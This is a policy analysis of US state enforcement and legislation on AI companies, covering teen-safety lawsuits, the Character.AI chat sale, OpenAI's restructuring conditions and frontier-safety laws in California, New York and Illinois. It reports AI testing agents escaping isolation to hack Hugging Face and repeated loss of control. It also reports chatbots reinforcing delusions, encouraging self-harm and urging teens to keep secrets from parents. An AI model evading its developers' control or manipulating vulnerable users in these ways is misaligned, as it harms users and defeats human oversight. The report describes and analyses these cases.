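Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair ones. They apply to chatbots as they do to other products. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers when its own tests suggest otherwise, an attorney general can sue. The state can ask a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make the company repay customers. It usually doesn't have to prove that a particular customer relied on the company's claim.

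Deception claims work best against companies that promise a lot. A state has less to call deceptive if a developer publishes nothing about safety, although the state could still argue that selling a dangerous product is unfair. If states rely heavily on deception claims, they could therefore discourage companies from discussing safety unless another law requires it.

Before suing, an attorney general can demand documents with a subpoena, and a company that refuses may have to defend its refusal in court. Attorneys general also send joint letters. These have no legal force, but they show a company how many states might sue and make it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about a danger.

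Charity law gives some attorneys general a different kind of power. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to benefit everyone, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

A settlement or court order normally binds only the company the state sued, which gives that company a reason to want its rivals to face the same restrictions. In August 2026, Meta agreed to new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

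### What preceded each product change

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI. Legislators later named SB 1119 after him. The table lists these and other pressures beside the changes the two companies made.

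| Date | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI; Texas's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| August 25, 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies that they will answer for knowingly harming children | |
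| August 26, 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| September 2, 2025 | | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| September 5, 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots | |
| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI | |
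| September 16, 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the US Senate | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages |
| September 29, 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243, its companion chatbot law | |
| October 28–29, 2025 | Two US senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | A day later, Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
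| November 25, 2025 | | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general ask AI companies for stronger safeguards against harmful and delusional answers | |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI agrees to settle with Garcia and other families; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 18, 2026 | California's legislature is close to passing SB 1119 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
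| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The companies' announcements came sooner after private lawsuits than after any other event in the table. Character.AI announced new protections on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day Raine's parents sued. But so much happened in August and September 2025 that the dates alone do not establish a single cause for the changes made that autumn.

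### OpenAI's parental controls

A parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if both agree. The parent can then set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice conversations, memory and image generation. Linking also applies stricter content limits to the teenager's account. The parent cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI can send an alert if its software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. OpenAI offered the controls to ChatGPT users generally, including those in states that had not complained.

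The Raine lawsuit probably determined when OpenAI announced the controls. In its post that day, the company said recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had led it to share its plans sooner than it intended. The letter from 44 attorneys general had arrived only a day earlier. The letter from California and Delaware came three days after OpenAI committed to a deadline, so it cannot have prompted the decision.

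Those two states apparently influenced the design. When OpenAI launched the controls, it named their attorneys general among the officials it had worked with on its approach. OpenAI had reason to cooperate because they were also deciding whether to object to its corporate restructuring, which was worth far more to the company than avoiding any consumer protection fine.

The controls are easy to avoid. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested them soon after the launch and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. He also found that an alert about a worrying conversation took about a day to reach the parent. For a teenager in immediate danger, the delay is a more serious problem than the loophole because the parent may find out too late to help.

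In the fall of 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT and three other leading chatbots and concluded that they were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots generally responded well to a single explicit message about suicide but missed warning signs that emerged gradually over a long conversation. An alert system that relies on software to detect distress could have the same weakness.

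### Age prediction

Parental controls only help teenagers whose parents set them up, so OpenAI also uses software to estimate users' ages from clues such as their stated age, how long they have had an account and when they use it. ChatGPT automatically limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play for users estimated to be under 18. Adults restricted by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI began applying the system to its consumer plans in January 2026 but planned to launch it later in the European Union because of local requirements.

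Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the plan on the day the bereaved parents testified in the Senate, writing that the company put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. OpenAI also had a commercial reason. The following month, Altman said age checks would let the company relax its restrictions for verified adults, including those on erotica.

SB 243 is an unlikely cause, since identifying users as minors could only add to OpenAI's duties under that law.

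To judge how well age prediction works, outsiders need to know how many teenagers it misses and how many adults it restricts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software flags 90% of the teenagers and 5% of the adults. It would miss 10 teenagers and restrict 45 adults, a third of everyone it restricted. OpenAI could miss fewer teenagers by flagging users on weaker evidence, but then more adults would have to submit a selfie or an identity document.

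### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI went much further than OpenAI by banning under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It phased in the ban with a two-hour daily limit, which it then reduced. Minors could still use the app's characters to make videos and stories. The company announced the ban without limiting it to particular states or countries.

Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI described the steps as "more conservative than our peers" but "the right thing to do". Its announcement also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters work. By then the FTC and Texas's attorney general had opened inquiries. The company may have mentioned regulators rather than the lawsuits because linking the ban to particular deaths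 could have looked like an admission.

State legislation explains less of Character.AI's decision to impose the ban. SB 243 did not require one, and Newsom had already vetoed AB 1064 when the company announced it. The senators' bill appeared only the day before, by which time the company must already have prepared its announcement. Garcia's lawsuit had been running for a year, and the company could expect more like it.

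The ban also cost Character.AI fairly little, since minors made up less than 10% of its users, according to its chief executive. A company that depended on teenagers might have fought much harder. The ban's effect depends on the company's age checks, which combine its own software with an outside verification service. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that, nearly a year later, the attorneys general still listed age checks among the issues any buyer of Character.AI would have to address. That shows they were not satisfied, but it doesn't show how many minors get through. A teenager who lost access could also move to a different companion app.

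### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, citing high costs and the prospect of litigation. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganize or sell itself under court supervision. A bankruptcy filing usually pauses private lawsuits, but states can continue cases enforcing their health, safety and consumer protection laws. States generally cannot collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process, so their main power is to decide what the company or its buyer may do next.

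Two days after the filing, a group of attorneys general told the court it needed to address the protection of minors and users' privacy before any sale, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. They did not yet object to a particular deal. On November 24, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the judge to reject the planned auction.

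The records came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to California, the data included chat histories linked to users' profiles, their internet addresses and risk scores the company gave to users it flagged. In some chats, users confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. A buyer could learn a great deal about a person from such conversations, and nobody could make them private again if the buyer misused them.

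The states' main legal argument was Character.AI's own promise not to sell personal information. When a bankruptcy sale would break a company's privacy policy, an independent ombudsman normally reviews the sale, and the judge must consider whether it would violate other laws. State consumer protection law can therefore affect the sale even though bankruptcy law is federal. The attorneys general also had practical reasons for concern. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was created a day before Character.AI picked it.

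In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. That exception matches the states' most prominent complaint, so their objection probably had some effect. The buyer may also have been glad to avoid records that could attract lawsuits. The sale still includes adults' conversations, even though the company's promise covered them too.

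### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring gave two attorneys general influence over how a frontier developer makes decisions, not just over one of its products. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. In 2024 the company proposed ending that control and turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, notes that the proposed nonprofit would have focused on philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

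Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan in October 2024 because the company is incorporated there. California's, Rob Bonta, had authority over the charity's assets in his state. After pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI credited its discussions with civic leaders and the two offices. Its account agrees with Delaware's, though each side might have preferred to take sole credit. Elon Musk's lawsuit and public criticism from civic leaders and former employees also mattered.

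Jennings and Bonta then negotiated conditions for allowing the revised plan. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, lets the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors. When directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Without that condition, a director could weigh the danger of a model against the revenue from releasing it.

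The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee enforces this priority. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

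Other conditions help the states check what OpenAI does:

- The nonprofit must have a second director who does not sit on the company's board within a year.
- The company must publish a report on its mission at least annually.
- Its senior leaders must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to changes such as a new controlling owner or a different mission for the company.

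The memorandum also commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but it does not mention parental controls or age prediction. OpenAI could presumably replace either with something weaker and still comply.

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta called the conditions concessions that would ensure OpenAI prioritized safety. Some of them were not entirely new. Kolter told a reporter that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing authority, according to Fortune (2025), and the memorandum likewise refers to a board decision from September 2024 and to "current practice". The memorandum mainly made the committee's powers harder to remove, because OpenAI needs Bonta's consent to end the agreement and must notify him before materially changing those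 powers.

Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Tyler Whitmer, one of the advocates behind Not For Private Gain, similarly said in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that he thought the safety committee had real power but might lack the will to use it.

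### How the safety committee has used its authority

When the agreements were new, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever delayed or blocked a release, the news agency UNB reported. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. The company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, counts this as compliance with the condition on halting releases.

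The testimony partly answers Weissman, since the committee has evidently slowed some releases. But Kolter did not name the models or give dates or reasons. Some delays may have come before the 2025 agreements, in which case the attorneys general did not cause them. OpenAI later withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents this as the company's choice, and the committee's role is unclear.

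In a more serious incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The company also did not run its usual monitors, which check models' written reasoning, on those tests.

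The committee's most specific power, to halt a release, was of little use here because the agents were running on models that OpenAI had not released. Its authority over safety practices during development was more relevant. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. After the damage had occurred, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

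Not For Private Gain argues that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has no dedicated staff. The evidence is a lack of public announcements, so OpenAI could easily correct the record if the claim is wrong. The coalition considered OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of the conditions, but potentially noncompliant with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. That rule is the hardest to check from outside because it concerns directors' reasons. Directors who let a risky test continue could say they believed it served the mission.

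The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second independent director on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. He also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that 9 of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, and suggests that the appointment may have been a response to the uproar over Hugging Face. The deadline could also explain the timing, and only the agreement explains why Christiano had to stay off the company's board, where he is a non-voting observer.

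OpenAI's safety staff may have become weaker over the same period. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The conditions require OpenAI to give the nonprofit reasonable resources, but they do not specify how many safety researchers the company must employ or how it must organize them.

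### Florida and the eight-state suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over ChatGPT's alleged safety risks. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts. All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By contrast, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023.

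The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it. The states argue that OpenAI violated their consumer protection laws by presenting such a product as safe.

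OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures suggest that typical use is fairly harmless, but they are weak evidence about the teenagers in the lawsuits, because a low average is compatible with a small number of people talking to ChatGPT for hours, and a student who uses it for homework may also confide in it.

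The company also said it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to regulating by lawsuit. If OpenAI loses, it might have to make changes that its competitors do not, and teenagers could switch to their chatbots. But the states can sue other companies later, as they did after their first cases against social media companies, and a settlement with OpenAI would give them a template.

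The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Those limits would reach far beyond chatbots and teenagers. A state judge would probably be much more willing to order a warning or a parental alert than to supervise what OpenAI trains in another state.

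### California's suit over the Hugging Face hack

The hack led several states to investigate OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by August 24 (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California served a subpoena on September 30. Jennings's office also served one, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The FTC was also investigating OpenAI and other developers at the time. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) also describes companies starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework from President Trump.

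Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

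During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages. A subpoena gives a state more information than a voluntary report would, but a company with good lawyers can still slow the process.

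OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On August 26, two days after news of Alabama's subpoena and before California opened its investigation, OpenAI had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. Given that timing, the hack is a more likely cause of those changes than state pressure.

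The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the nonprofit and the company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. Bonta has also asked the judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations.

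A court order on testing could affect OpenAI's conduct more than the penalties would. OpenAI does not test a separate model for each state, so an order for stronger isolation or monitoring would in practice protect people outside California too. Bonta is seeking that order under laws that predate AI, although California now has SB 53, a statute on frontier developers' safety practices.

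## California and New York's laws on frontier AI safety

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first state law aimed at the catastrophes that the most advanced AI models might cause. New York enacted its own law that December and rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble California's. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides how much to commit to in its framework.

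### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047, by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Eight California members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the state bill (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed it that September.

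One of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it failed to address smaller developers, according to CIO Dive. This is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also focuses on the largest companies. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have let the state argue that a developer had been careless with a dangerous model, while SB 53 mainly imposes what Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls disclosure and transparency obligations.

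In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025 and did not argue for or against any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they do and outsiders can check it. It also advised governments to keep updating the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers.

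According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report may have given Wiener the go-ahead to expand SB 53. The bill had begun as a narrower one on whistleblowers and public computing. On July 9, 2025, Wiener added disclosure rules for the largest AI companies and credited the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. For example, a company must describe how it uses outside evaluators but need not give them any particular access.

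### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

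A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind counts as large because it belongs to Google. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also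 does not cover the harms to individual teenagers that led to the chatbot laws.

### What a large developer must do

The safety framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

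Suppose a large developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally to write code from February, and releases it in June. Its framework must cover the internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, so the public might learn nothing until June, when the developer must publish a report with the release. The report must summarize the risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Lending the model to a testing firm in April would not have triggered the report, because the law doesn't count access for evaluation as deployment.

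Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

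A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while training models might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*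 (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is a slight overstatement, because SB 53 preserves every employee's right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents.

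SB 53 also overrides any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a city or county adopted on or after January 1, 2025. If a California city copied Bloomington's ban on superintelligence, SB 53 would probably override it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a new one, much of it word for word from SB 53. Hochul signed the bill on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

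| | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Adopt a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles ten topics | Publish and follow a framework on the same ten topics |
| Companies with the most duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
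| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The change to the main duty matters most. Under the original text, New York could have argued that a company's safeguards were inadequate even if the company had kept every promise in its documents. The amended text requires the state to find a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a broken promise.

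New York's amended act copies parts of California's SB 53 but differs in several ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have reason to believe it has occurred. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the state's approval in New York but only has to notify the state in California. The New York act also has no whistleblower chapter like SB 53's.

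New York also created an office to administer the law within its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. From 2027, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has paid its share of the office's costs and filed a disclosure statement that includes its major owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The developers' payments could prevent the kind of staff shortage that hampered New York City's enforcement of its hiring law. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York may be able to strengthen its law without new legislation.

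### Illinois, and a stronger bill in Massachusetts

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker made Illinois the third state with a frontier safety law. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the statute as combining features of California's and New York's laws: a published framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection, and a disclosure statement with a fee. The law also overrides local AI regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Chicago has much less room to set its own AI rules.

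The main new requirement in Illinois's law is a yearly audit, in which an independent third party retained by the developer checks that it complies with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the company had promised only a weak test and ran it, the auditor would have little to object to. New York City's bias audits, which have no passing score, share this weakness.

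Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois made the rules more or less uniform. Levi and colleagues see an addition to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model, because the definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. The second description seems better for now, because a developer could satisfy the main requirements of all three states by writing one detailed framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and protecting its whistleblowers. It would still have to deal with three regulators and pay two sets of fees. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators hoped for a national standard led by states and estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

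Massachusetts could go further than California and New York under a frontier safety measure that its Senate added to an economic development bill in July. Large developers would have to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and update them every 180 days. A third party would have to evaluate the models themselves, not just the company's paperwork, within 30 days of each assessment. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) called the safeguards potentially the strictest of any state's.

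The Massachusetts proposal may well fail. The House passed its version of the bill 148-2 without any rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30. It will fail unless the chambers agree on a text and pass it by January 5, 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

### What the companies were already doing

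All five of the leading American developers had a safety framework before Newsom signed SB 53:

| Developer | Framework | First published | Latest version before the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | September 2025 |
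| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 |

The five companies produced these documents independently of SB 53. They had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", and objected only that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

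Anthropic responded to SB 53 partly by relabeling what it already did. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, and said that much of the law matched what it had done since 2023. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI's larger revision came later. By August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

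For the other three companies, the best test of SB 53's effect is whether their frameworks added something that the law requires and the earlier version lacked. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework already covered some internal uses of its models, so internal use would be a poor test for that company. Loss of control would be a poor test for xAI, whose August framework already discussed it. It is a better test for Meta, whose 2025 framework concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades its developer's control, so Meta could not comply by simply reposting the old document.

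The rule on the timing of reports probably requires more change from developers. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one and said the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card the following month. A large developer that released a new frontier model without a report in 2026 would risk a penalty. The law can't ensure that the report is thorough, but a company can no longer use a release deadline as an excuse for not having one.

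Before the law, no company had a routine duty to tell a California agency about the dangers of models it was using only internally. The summaries that developers must now send the state may be the law's most valuable product, since a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. But outsiders can't read them, and a company can comply by sending a bland summary that contains very little information.

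### Europe as another explanation

The European Union's rules could have produced many of the same changes. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code commits signatories to write a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market, and to include in it at least one risk tier for capabilities that no current model has. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks.

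OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. These four companies would have needed a framework for Europe even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it. A change in Meta's framework would therefore be somewhat better evidence of California's influence than the same change in Google's.

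The European code mostly asks developers to send detailed information to the EU's AI Office, while SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks on their websites. If a developer starts publishing more of its framework, SB 53 is therefore the more likely cause. Changes in how it classifies risks or tests for manipulation more likely come from the European code. The companies' own earlier commitments are enough to explain most of their other practices, including the decision to assess catastrophic risk at all.

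### A framework the company can rewrite

SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but only while the company keeps them in its framework. A company can quickly withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world would not be safer if one developer stopped while its rivals continued.

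Nothing in the law prevented this. A large developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the change, and the justification doesn't have to be a good one. The 30-day rule may not have applied, because Anthropic had designated a different document as its framework under SB 53. If the pause commitment was only in the voluntary policy, California could not have enforced it, though the attorney general might still have sued if Anthropic had made misleading statements about it.

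SB 53 may also discourage ambitious promises. A company could owe a penalty for breaking a promise to pause, but not for declining to make one. This gives every company the law covers a reason to keep its legally required document modest and put bolder commitments in a voluntary one. Anthropic attributed its change to competition, not liability, and there is no good evidence that SB 53 caused it.

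The duty to explain changes still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly edit the framework it has adopted under SB 53. If it removes a safeguard, it has to give a reason that employees, customers and journalists can dispute. Whether this restrains a company depends on how much it cares about their criticism. Anthropic, for example, faced plenty of criticism for dropping its pause commitment and did not restore it.

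### The Midas Project's complaint

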